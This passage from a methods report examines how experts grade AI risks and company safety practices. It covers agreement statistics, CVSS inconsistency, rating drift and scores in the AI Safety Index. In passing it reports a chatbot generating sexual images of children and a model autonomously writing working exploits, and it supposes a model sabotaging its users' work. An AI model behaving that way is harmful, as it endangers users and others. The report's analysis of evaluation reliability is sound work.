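| Rater 1 says "low" | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1 says "high" | 5 | 0 |

The raters agree on 90% of the systems. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), which is −0.05. If they had agreed on 45 "low" systems and 45 "high" ones, and disagreed on the other ten, with each rating five of them "high", they would still have agreed on 90%. But the chance level would have been 50%, and kappa would have been 0.80.

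Kappa therefore depends on how common each grade is, known as prevalence. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement on two grades as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases the raters call "high". In the first example, chance agreement by this formula is 9.5% and AC1 is 0.89. Agreement on the same 100 pairs of ratings can therefore look no better than chance under kappa and excellent under AC1.

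The better choice depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone who wants to know how often a second opinion would match the first can use the 90% agreement figure. If a "high" grade stops a release, it matters more whether the raters pick out the same dangerous systems, and in the example they never do. Reporting agreement separately for each grade shows this. The other rater matched 180 of the 190 "low" grades (95%) and none of the ten "high" ones.

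The same problem occurs in real data. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently judged whether each criticism was correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms by human reviewers, but kappa was only 0.12.

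| Who wrote the criticisms | Criticisms judged twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | "Incorrect" verdicts that the other scientist shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 | About 20% |
| AI models | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 | About 54% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappas to prevalence, since the scientists judged most criticisms correct, and they rely on AC1 instead. But the low kappas also reflect real disagreement about which criticisms to reject. The last column uses the published figures to estimate how often one scientist rejected a criticism that the other had rejected, assuming both rejected equal shares. The estimate is only about a fifth for human reviewers' criticisms but more than half for AI-written ones, a difference that the percentages and AC1 barely show.

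The choice of statistic can also change which question looks hardest to answer consistently. The scientists agreed on 88.0% of judgements about whether a criticism had enough evidence, but on 59.9% of judgements about its significance, which they graded on three levels. Kappa was nevertheless higher for significance (0.31) than for evidence (0.12). AC1 gave the opposite order, with 0.44 for significance and 0.86 for evidence.

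### Statistics for ordered grades

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between "negligible" and "catastrophic" like one between neighbouring grades. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights measure each disagreement by the number of grades separating the two ratings, and quadratic weights use the square of that number. With quadratic weights, a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Both choices assume something about the size of the steps between grades, as does averaging numbered grades.

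Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but works with any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing. It also estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled ratings, whereas kappa uses each rater's own proportions. If one rater gives every system a 2 and another gives every system a 4, kappa is 0 and alpha is close to −1. A negative alpha can therefore mean only that raters use different parts of the scale.

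The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases:

ICC = V(cases) ÷ [V(cases) + V(raters) + V(error)]

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. V(raters) comes from differences in leniency, and V(error) covers everything else. The formula treats grades as equally spaced numbers. The ICC also depends on how varied the cases are, even when the raters are equally precise. If leniency and error add up to a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.80 when the cases have a variance of 2, but only 0.26 when they have a variance of 0.18.

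### Strong and weak agreement

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research agreed well when they graded how much detail AI evaluation reports gave about seven topics, such as bias, privacy and carbon emissions. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results without a full method, and 3 for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. Two people independently graded 390 items. Alpha was 0.75 for the 140 items from reports that developers published at release and 0.83 for the 250 from later sources. Only 15 of the 390 pairs of grades differed by more than one point.

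Agreement was apparently even stronger on suicide risk. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses a four-tier rubric for online posts. The lowest tier covers posts that mention suicide but show no sign that the writer is at risk. The next three cover passive thoughts of death, active thoughts with signs of planning, and an attempt or immediate danger. One psychiatrist wrote the rubric and graded 516 posts. He and two colleagues from his department then independently graded 20 of them, with no joint training. Quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.938 and 0.957 for each pair. Each pair disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts, never by more than one tier.

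Krishnan and colleagues warn that 20 posts are too few for a precise estimate. If two raters disagree on three of 20 posts, their true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The researchers claim only that psychiatrists other than the author can understand the rubric.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three other psychiatrists agreed far less when they rated chatbots. They rated 360 answers that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm. They had first spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and comparing practice ratings, much as in frame-of-reference training, but the pooled ICC for a single rater was still only 0.27. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings has an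 ICC of 0.53, and reaching 0.75, which the researchers call "excellent", would take about nine similar raters.

| Study | What the experts graded | Exact agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct | 85% | Kappa 0.12 |
| Reuel and colleagues | Detail in AI evaluation reports | 85% | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Suicide risk in online posts | 85% to 90% | Weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |
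| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety of chatbot answers | 33% (psychiatrists A and C) | ICC 0.27 |

The experts in the top three rows gave identical grades about equally often, but their corrected figures range from 0.12 to 0.96. Much of that difference comes from the mix of cases and the choice of statistic. The suicide posts covered the whole scale, partly because the researchers favoured tiers with few posts when collecting the sample. If the 20 posts had been split evenly between two neighbouring tiers, three disagreements would have given a weighted kappa of about 0.70 instead of 0.94.

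If the four models tended to give answers of similar quality, that may also have lowered the ICC for the chatbot answers. But psychiatrists A and C gave the same rating only a third of the time, so the low ICC also reflects real disagreement.

### Why did some experts agree more?

The difference in agreement between the two groups of psychiatrists likely comes from what they had to judge. A rater can check whether a suicidal post mentions a method, or whether an evaluation report describes its method. But to rate the likelihood of harm from a chatbot's answer, a psychiatrist had to predict how an unknown person would react to it. Training does not explain the difference, because the group that had trained together agreed less.

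The chatbot study offers some support for this, because the same three psychiatrists rated the same answers on every factor. The ICC was 0.30 for active listening, which raters can largely see in the text, and 0.16 for the likelihood of harm. But it was lowest, at 0.09, for boundaries (how clearly the answer stated the chatbot's limits), even though raters can see that in the text too. The psychiatrists disagreed about what the chatbot should have written.

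Narrow rubrics probably also help experts agree. The suicide rubric has one question, and each tier corresponds to a different clinical response, from emergency care down to making resources available. With the chatbot rubric, psychiatrists gave every answer eight ratings, some of which overlapped. Their ratings for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so the two questions produced little more information than one.

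The psychiatrists who graded suicide posts worked in one department, while Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose raters with different specialities and approaches to treatment. Close colleagues may agree because they learned the same way of assessing patients, and psychiatrists elsewhere might use the same rubric differently.

Because the studies differ in all these respects, we can't tell from them how much each difference matters. Researchers could find out by having two groups of psychiatrists, one from a single department and one from several, grade the same conversations with both rubrics. A panel of experts from rival schools of thought who use a broad rubric to forecast unprecedented harm from AI resembles the chatbot study more than the other three, so for now its organisers should expect substantial disagreement.

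### Software flaws and the experts who changed their minds

Official guidance doesn't guarantee agreement either. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide how urgently to fix software flaws. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to a grade from "none" to "critical". Under the CVSS specification, scores should not depend on who assigns them.

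In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to assess four flaws each. For one in Google Chrome, about 70% said the attack came over a network and 30% said it was local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% said local and 40% said network. The official examples agree with the majority in both cases, so a large minority was wrong each time.

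The mistakes are understandable, because in both attacks the victim receives harmful content from the internet and then opens it in a program on their own computer. One participant pointed out that Chrome does not open a network port for the attacker to target. But a single answer can change the grade. Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that gives an attacker full control without any help from the user scores 9.8 ("critical") if the attack is over a network and 8.4 ("high") if it is local.

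The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of answers with the spread that random choices would produce. The coefficient was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat, and they describe both as "poor". Kim and colleagues call a kappa of 0.28 "fair". Researchers disagree about the cut-points for these labels.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users had described as troublesome, so their results may exaggerate disagreement on ordinary cases. An older study they cite, by Holm and Afridi, chose most of its vulnerabilities at random from the US National Vulnerability Database. Its participants' severity grades differed from the database's in 38% of assessments. Some of these differences may reflect mistakes in the database, which other researchers have found to contain errors.

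Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants assessed the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity grades. That figure probably counts anyone who changed at least one of their four grades. If so, and if the changes were independent, about a quarter of the individual grades would have changed, which is still a lot for experts reassessing the same flaws. Experts who don't reliably agree with their own earlier grades are unlikely to agree reliably with their colleagues.

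In the main survey, 85% of assessors considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. The inconsistency appeared to depend more on the system's unclear questions than on assessors' experience or knowledge of the guidance, although 30% had never read the documentation.

### When the top of the scale hides disagreement

Experts can also appear to agree because the scale can't record their differences. Saeri and colleagues' panel reached consensus on 81% of "extremely vulnerable" items but only 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ones. Their definition of consensus partly explains the gap. Another possible reason is that "extremely" was the highest grade available, so any experts who would have graded an item higher had to choose it too.

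Suppose two panels of experts form impressions on a continuous scale. One panel's impressions average 3 and the other's average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each expert then rounds to the nearest grade from 1 to 5.

| Grade | Panel with an average impression of 3 | Panel with an average impression of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 1% |
| 3 | 38% | 6% |
| 4 | 24% | 24% |
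| 5 | 7% | 69% |
| Within one grade of the median | 87% | 93% |

The panel on the right meets both of the study's conditions for consensus (over 60% on the median grade and at least 90% within one grade of it). The panel on the left meets neither, although its members disagree no more than those on the right. If the scale went up to 7, the apparent consensus on the right would disappear, because the 69% who chose 5 would split into 38% for grade 5, 24% for grade 6 and 7% for grade 7.

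Some of the agreement in the MIT study is probably genuine, perhaps because clear cases are easier to judge. The experts also reached consensus that companies providing computing power, cloud services and data are "minimally vulnerable" to most of the risks. That is the second-lowest grade, so the end of the scale had less influence on this result.

The top severity grade in the MIT rubric can hide large differences between experts' estimates. An expert who expects 2 million deaths and another who expects 800 million would both choose "catastrophic" and count as agreeing perfectly. Organisers can reveal such differences by adding a higher grade, or by asking everyone who chooses the top grade to estimate the number of deaths.

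When experts give most cases the top grade, the percentage of identical grades rises, but kappa and the ICC can fall because the grades barely distinguish one case from another. A report that gives only one of these figures could therefore make the same panel look united or deeply divided, depending on which figure it chose.

### Which disagreements should a panel keep?

Organisers often treat disagreement as error and try to remove it by training people or averaging their grades. That makes more sense when someone has misread a case than when the experts understand the case and the rubric and still disagree.

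Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists to find out which of these had happened. On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while psychiatrist A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. C said an answer deserved a high grade only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. Both positions are reasonable, but if 3 were the pass mark, A would pass every answer and C would fail at least 332. Averaging a 4 from A and a 2 from C would give a bare pass of 3, although neither psychiatrist gave the answer that grade.

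Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which the researchers interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But their counts suggest a steady difference in standards, which is enough to make alpha negative. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A had rated 4 and to 89% of the rest, so C's grades had little to do with A's.

The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from incompatible clinical philosophies and that better measurement cannot remove it. Their evidence is strong on boundaries but weaker overall. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. The interviews also took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been justifying grades they had given for other reasons.

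The paper describes all eight scales as running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but it interprets C's high scores for harm as meaning more harm. If the description of the scales is correct, C saw less potential harm than the others did, which would not fit the paper's description of C as consistently stricter.

Asking experts to grade some cases twice would help to distinguish inconsistency from settled disagreement. Suppose two experts disagree on 40% of cases. If each changes 35% of their own grades the second time, much of the disagreement is probably inconsistency. If each changes only 2%, they are applying different standards or hold different beliefs about the cases. The organisers should then ask for their reasons, because the right response depends on which it is.

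| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip or misreading | The expert changes the grade when someone points out the mistake | Correct the grade |
| An unclear rubric | The experts agree on the facts but interpret the definition differently | Rewrite the definition and grade the case again |
| Different forecasts | They interpret the definition in the same way but expect different outcomes | Keep both forecasts and publish the spread |
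| Different values | They expect the same outcomes but disagree about what is acceptable | Report the result under each standard |

The CVSS answers about Chrome and Acrobat mostly belong in the row for an unclear rubric. Participants had sensible reasons for their answers, but there is no important reason to keep two meanings of "network", so the maintainers can choose one and explain it better. By contrast, the two groups of cybersecurity experts who disagreed about the hacking puzzles made different forecasts, and a panel should keep both.

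Disagreement over a single grade can have several of these causes. In the chatbot study, two factual questions could replace the boundaries grade: does the answer state that it comes from an AI, and does it suggest professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. Whether suggesting professional help is enough on its own would still be a question of values. A developer or regulator who has to act can choose a standard, state it in the rubric and publish how many answers would have passed under the other standard.

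## Why do grades drift when a scale is used repeatedly?

Rating drift is a change over time in how people apply a scale, as distinct from a change in the thing they are grading. It can happen even when the rubric states the standard. Some panels grade the same companies every six months, and readers naturally take a better grade as a sign that a company has improved, but the panel may instead be applying the scale differently.

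### Five reasons for a different grade

Suppose a panel graded a chatbot "low" last year because it estimated the yearly chance of a data leak at 0.8%, and the rubric defined "low" as under 1%. This year the panel grades the same chatbot "moderate". Any of the following could explain the change.

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk | The developer connected the chatbot to medical records, and the chance of a leak rose to 2% |
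| The evidence | The chance was 2% all along, but testers only found the fault this year |
| The rubric | The organisers lowered the cut-point between "low" and "moderate" from 1% to 0.5% |
| The panel | Several lenient members left, and stricter ones replaced them |
| The raters' own cut-points | The same people still put the chance at 0.8%, but they now call anything above 0.5% "moderate" |

A higher grade means the chatbot has become more dangerous only if the risk itself changed. If only the evidence changed, the chatbot was just as dangerous last year and last year's grade was wrong. Anyone can spot a revised rubric by comparing the two versions, and a new panel by comparing the membership lists, although the lists don't show how much stricter the new members are. When raters move their own cut-points, no document records it, and the raters may not notice it themselves.

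These causes can also cancel out, so an unchanged grade doesn't prove that nothing has changed. If a developer halves its chatbot's risk while the panel becomes twice as strict, the grade stays the same despite the improvement.

### Judging threats when they become rare

One reason raters move their cut-points is that the thing they are looking for has become more or less common. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people widened their concept of a threat as threats became rarer, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes this effect as a shift to a more "liberal" criterion, meaning that people need less evidence to say yes.

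Older research usually found the opposite, that people tend to become more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives the example of breast cancer screening, where perhaps 0.5% of images show cancer. At such low rates, people typically miss more of the targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. They also tend to give up a visual search sooner when they find nothing.

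Either shift would distort a panel's account of progress. Suppose a panel privately scores 1,000 AI products for danger from 0 to 10 and grades anything from 6 upwards "high". In the first year, 300 products qualify. By the second year, developers have fixed many faults, so only 100 products score 6 or more, and another 150 score between 5 and 6. Sixty of the 100 score at least 7.

| Cut-point in the second year | Products graded "high" | Apparent fall from 300 |
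|---|---|---|
| Still 6 | 100 | 67% |
| Lowered to 5 | 250 | 17% |
| Raised to 7 | 60 | 80% |

A panel that began to use "high" more broadly would hide most of the improvement, while one that became more reluctant to use it would exaggerate the improvement and miss 40 products that its original standard would have caught.

In the two experiments reported in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people missed rare targets more often than common ones, and it made no difference whether the targets were threatening.

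*Effects of prevalence and feedback* treats both shifts as reliable and cites work by Lyu and colleagues in which the direction could depend on whether people get feedback after each judgement. This is plausible because someone who is told of each false alarm soon learns that targets are rare, while someone without feedback can only compare each case with earlier ones. AI risk panels seldom learn whether a grade was right, so a widening concept of risk may be their more likely problem. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that prevalence and feedback in one set of images had lasting effects on later decisions.

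These experiments involved finding or classifying things in images. An expert who grades an AI company has weeks to read documents and can consult a written definition. Both should limit the drift, though the definition should help less if it relies on words such as "adequate" or "robust". Once most companies publish a safety policy, a reviewer may begin to penalise vague passages that seemed minor when half the companies had no policy.

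### The previous case and the tired marker

Range-frequency theory describes how the whole set of cases affects a grade, but the case immediately before can also affect it. In a contrast effect, the judgement moves away from the previous case, so a product with a 5% chance of leaking data seems safer after one with a 20% chance than after one with a 0.1% chance.

If the organisers shuffle the cases for each rater, contrast effects mostly add noise. A fixed order is worse. Suppose reviewers always grade company B straight after company A, which has the best practices in the industry. B's grade will be consistently somewhat too low. If the organisers then insert a very weak company between them, B's grade may rise even though its practices haven't changed, and readers will mistake the rise for progress.

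Raters can also become gradually stricter or more lenient during a long task. Suppose an examination marker grows stricter by one mark out of 100 each week for five weeks. Scripts marked in the last week get four marks fewer than they would have got in the first. If the board distributed the scripts at random, the candidates should be about equally good each week, so a steady fall in the average would reveal the drift. If the scripts arrived school by school, the fall could instead mean that the later schools had weaker candidates.

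Drift is harder to detect when a panel grades AI companies, because the companies themselves change between rounds. If the panel's average falls, the companies could have got worse, the reviewers could have got stricter, or both.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The AI Safety Index, which grades companies' safety practices, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since December 2024.

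For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The indicators belong to six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

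Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain in their area of expertise. Nobody told them how much weight to give each indicator. The organisers converted the letters into numbers using the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and an F 0. They averaged the experts' numbers within each domain, then averaged the six domains equally to get the overall score.

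Letting experts choose the weights helps them use their knowledge, but it also creates another way for grades to drift. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company deserves a B (3.0) for its results on safety tests and a D (1.0) for its handling of accidents. If the tests count for three quarters of the domain, the result is 2.5, a C+. If a year of bad news leads the reviewer to give accidents three quarters of the weight instead, the result is 1.5, a D+, even though the reviewer's opinion of the company's test results and accident handling hasn't changed. The report acknowledges that this discretion is in tension with consistency.

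The conversion also leaves a larger gap between grades at the bottom of the scale. A D is worth 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0, so changing a D- to an F lowers the score by more than twice as much as changing a D to a D-. Scores for the weakest companies can therefore vary widely when reviewers disagree about whether a little evidence deserves a D- or an F.

### Four editions side by side

The table gives the overall scores from every edition.

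| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
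| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |

The value of each letter grade stayed the same, so it cannot explain any of the changes, but the indicators did change. The web page for Summer 2025 lists 33 indicators, although the two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives the number as 34. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the organisers dropped two indicators and added six, so 31 of the 37 in the 2026 edition had also been in the 2025 edition in some form.

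The panel changed as well. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj served on all four panels. Two of the six reviewers from Summer 2025 had left by Summer 2026 and three others had joined, so nearly half of the 2026 panel had not graded the companies a year earlier.

OpenAI's overall score rose by 0.78 points between the first two editions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), OpenAI declined to take part in that edition's survey, and companies that didn't engage lost one grade step in the transparency domain. This penalty explains little of the rise, because one step in one of six domains changes the overall score by only about 0.05 points.

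OpenAI's grade for the whole transparency domain rose from D- to B, which accounts for roughly half of its overall improvement. But the two grades measured different things. In 2024 the domain covered lobbying on safety rules and testimony to policymakers. By Summer 2025 the organisers had renamed it "information sharing", moved lobbying to governance and added indicators such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. OpenAI may well have become more open, but the change in grade doesn't measure how much.

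The lobbying indicator moved again in Winter 2025, from governance to information sharing. Anthropic's governance grade then fell from A- to B-, even though the Future of Life Institute listed better governance among the company's recent improvements because Anthropic had revealed more about its whistleblower policy. Moving the indicator may have lowered the grade, since the same edition described Anthropic as relatively supportive of safety laws. Two new reviewers had also joined the panel, and either they or the existing members may have graded more strictly.

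### A steady score with moving parts

Anthropic's domain grades suggest more change than its overall score, which went from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66. The domain grades come from the Summer 2025 web page, the Future of Life Institute's two-page *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the Summer 2026 report.

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
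| Current harms | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | A- | B+ |

Every domain grade changed at least once, and the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the last two editions, four grades rose and two fell.

The most puzzling grades are those for safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for testing dangerous abilities and responding to them. In Summer 2026, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening its own framework's promise to pause development. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-. The rest of the framework may have improved enough to compensate, since reviewers considered it the most detailed in the industry and praised its outside reviews. Reviewers may also have given promises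 less weight, or some may have lowered their expectations after several companies weakened their promises at once.

DeepSeek's score is the least steady, rising from 0.37 to 1.02 in five months and falling to 0.47 seven months later. Its grade for risk assessment went from F to D and back to F. In Winter 2025 the organisers were still urging DeepSeek to publish basic evaluations of its models, and in Summer 2026 they wrote that the weakest companies offered little or nothing to assess. If DeepSeek had published very little both times, the drop from D to F probably reflects harsher grading of missing evidence more than a change in the company's conduct.

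A change in the panel's attitude to China could explain the earlier rise, but not the fall. By Winter 2025 the organisers had added an explanation of Chinese regulation for reviewers, and Yi Zeng, a researcher in Beijing, had joined the panel. The scores of DeepSeek and Z.ai both rose by at least half a point. Both scores fell in Summer 2026, although reviewers still had the explanation and Zeng was still on the panel.

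A real deterioration is more plausible for xAI, whose score fell by 0.52 between the last two editions. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and criticised the company over reports that its chatbot had generated sexual images of children. But xAI also stopped answering the survey, which left reviewers with less evidence and counts against it in the information-sharing domain. Part of the fall may therefore reflect reduced disclosure rather than worse practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that the two are difficult to distinguish.

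### Changes too small to interpret

OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, but that moved it from just above to just below 2.3, the cutoff for a C+. The scorecard shows a C with a downward arrow, while the text of the same report still says C+.

The fall shown by the arrow may reflect only one reviewer's change of mind about one of the six domains. If all seven reviewers graded OpenAI in every domain, one reviewer lowering one grade from B to C would have reduced the overall score by 0.024 (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), enough to turn 2.31 into a C. The effect would have been larger if fewer reviewers had graded that domain.

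Anthropic's score rose even less, from 2.64 in Summer 2025 to 2.66 in Summer 2026. OpenAI's score rose more over the same year, from 2.10 to 2.28, but by less than the difference between a C and a C+. OpenAI's gain could come from better practices, the six added indicators or the three reviewers who had joined since.

Comparing the last two editions avoids some of these problems, because all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 remained and six of the seven reviewers had served before. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, went into the current harms domain. Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D-, and a reviewer cited a jury's $375 million finding over children's safety. Because the indicator for such incidents was new, part of the lower grade may reflect conduct that received less scrutiny in earlier editions.

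The grades of the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16 points on average, but Meta's rose by 0.22 and DeepSeek's fell by 0.55. Reviewers becoming uniformly stricter can't fully explain this, because that would have lowered every company's grade by about the same amount. The differences may reflect changes in the companies' conduct, but they could also come from a new indicator or a harsher view of missing evidence, either of which would affect some companies more than others.

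### What confidential grades conceal

The organisers keep each reviewer's grades confidential so that reviewers can criticise powerful companies candidly, which is a reasonable aim. But as a result, outsiders can't separate the effect of the new reviewers from changes in how the other four graded.

The table shows three hypothetical scenarios that would produce Anthropic's published scores for the summers of 2025 and 2026. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone graded every domain and that the two reviewers who later left gave an average of 2.64.

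| The four who stayed, 2025 | The same four, 2026 | The three who joined | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.69 | 2.64, then 2.66 |
| 2.64 | 2.34 | 3.09 | 2.64, then 2.66 |
| 2.64 | 2.94 | 2.29 | 2.64, then 2.66 |

In the middle row, all four people who graded Anthropic in both summers think worse of it than before, but three newcomers who grade more generously hide the change in the average. In the bottom row, the same four people see a clear improvement, and stricter newcomers hide it. The published averages are equally consistent with all three rows.

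Real panels are even harder to reconstruct because not every reviewer grades every domain. An expert might grade existential safety one year and skip it the next, which would change the domain's average even if nobody joined or left the panel.

Publishing the individual grades would settle only part of the question. If they showed that the four continuing reviewers had lowered Anthropic's grade by 0.3, readers would know that the newcomers weren't responsible. They still wouldn't know whether Anthropic's practices had deteriorated or the four had become stricter, because either would produce the same grades.

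Reviewers' written comments help a little in distinguishing real change from drift. When a reviewer cites a new event, such as a broken promise, real change is more plausible. But reviewers more often explain why a grade is low than why it is lower than last time.

### Does a fixed standard rise with the technology?

The grading sheets ask reviewers to use absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. For safety practices, this can mean either checking whether a company does certain things, such as testing whether its models can help with cyberattacks, or judging whether its precautions are adequate for the models it builds.

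Counting a company's safety practices and judging whether they are adequate give different results when the models improve. According to the Summer 2026 report, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A company that ran the same tests and used the same safeguards before and after building such a model would keep its grade if the reviewer counted practices, but would probably lose marks if the reviewer judged adequacy. The lower grade would be drift if the reviewer had switched from counting practices to judging adequacy, perhaps without realising it, but not if they had judged adequacy all along.

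New laws can have a similar effect. For Summer 2026, the organisers gave reviewers a summary of state laws in California, New York and Illinois alongside the European code of practice, stressing that it was background and not an official rubric. Even so, a reviewer who learns that the law now requires companies to publish a safety framework may give a company less credit for publishing one, because the same practice now meets expectations instead of exceeding them.

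### When developers grade their own systems

AI developers also use ordered levels for their own models. A typical safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and lists the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them. The developer writes the rubric, gathers most of the evidence, chooses the assessors and decides what happens next, so it can cause every kind of change in the first table except, perhaps, an unintended change in the risk itself.

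A developer can also keep its thresholds and change what they trigger. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". This changes the response to a grade rather than the grade itself, so a model could receive the same danger level as before, but readers could no longer infer that the company will pause.

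Reviewers complained that, under some of the new conditions, companies no longer have to apply their rules strictly when rivals don't apply similar ones. This makes an absolute standard partly relative. If every company relaxes its rules because the others have, each can claim to follow its own framework while the whole industry takes more risk.

Vague thresholds make it hard to tell when the meaning of a grade has changed. Suppose a developer rates the risk that one model will sabotage its users' work as "very low" and rates its successor "low". If the framework defines "very low" as under 1 in 10,000 per year, readers can at least ask how the estimate changed. If it offers only a description, they would struggle to tell whether the new model is more dangerous, the testers found a fault that the old model shared, or the staff became more cautious about using the most reassuring label. The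 Summer 2026 reviewers found that frameworks rarely contain quantitative thresholds.

A higher risk grade can reflect more thorough testing rather than a riskier model. Suppose two developers have equally risky models, and one spends a month looking for faults while the other spends a week. The first is likely to find more problems and give its model a higher grade. If it tests its next model for two months, the grade may rise again, even if that model is slightly safer. Anyone comparing the grades would need to know how thoroughly the developers tested each model.

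## How can drift be detected and corrected?

To tell drift from a real change in the systems, organisers need something that stays the same between rounds. They can have raters grade old cases again, give everyone the same fictional cases, keep an old rubric in use beside a new one, or add a rater that doesn't change, such as a fixed version of a language model.

### Grading old cases again

A reference case is one that the panel grades again in each round. The organisers keep the evidence that raters saw the first time and hand out the same file in later rounds, without the earlier grade. They mix it in with the new cases so that raters don't treat it differently. If its grade falls, the change must have come from the raters, because the file describes the system exactly as it did before.

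School examiners already check for drift. NAEP, the national assessment of American pupils, has its current markers score a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old ones. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) describes a similar check, which used benchmark essays to see whether markers became stricter, less accurate or more likely to give particular grades.

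AI systems are harder to disguise than pupils' essays. An expert who receives the file on a famous chatbot may remember its grade and will know what happened after its release. Organisers can choose obscure systems and remove names and dates, but they can't make experts forget what they have learned since.

Suppose the reference cases averaged 3.0 in round one and 2.4 in round two, and a new system gets 2.8 in round two. The panel has become 0.6 of a grade more lenient, so it would have given the new system about 3.4 in round one. Comparing the uncorrected 2.8 with the old average of 3.0 would make the new system look safer than the average reference case, although the panel considers it riskier.

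The shift of 0.6 is an estimate. If ten reference cases had changes with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the shift would run from about 0 to 1.2, and the corrected grade would be between 2.8 and 4.0. With 40 reference cases, the corrected grade would be between 3.1 and 3.7.

### When adding a constant goes wrong

Adding 0.6 to every new grade assumes that the raters' grades shifted by the same amount across the scale. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) describes raters who break this assumption because their grades move towards the middle or the ends of the scale over time. In the table, a panel has become reluctant to use the top grades.

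| Reference case | Average grade in round one | Average grade in round two |
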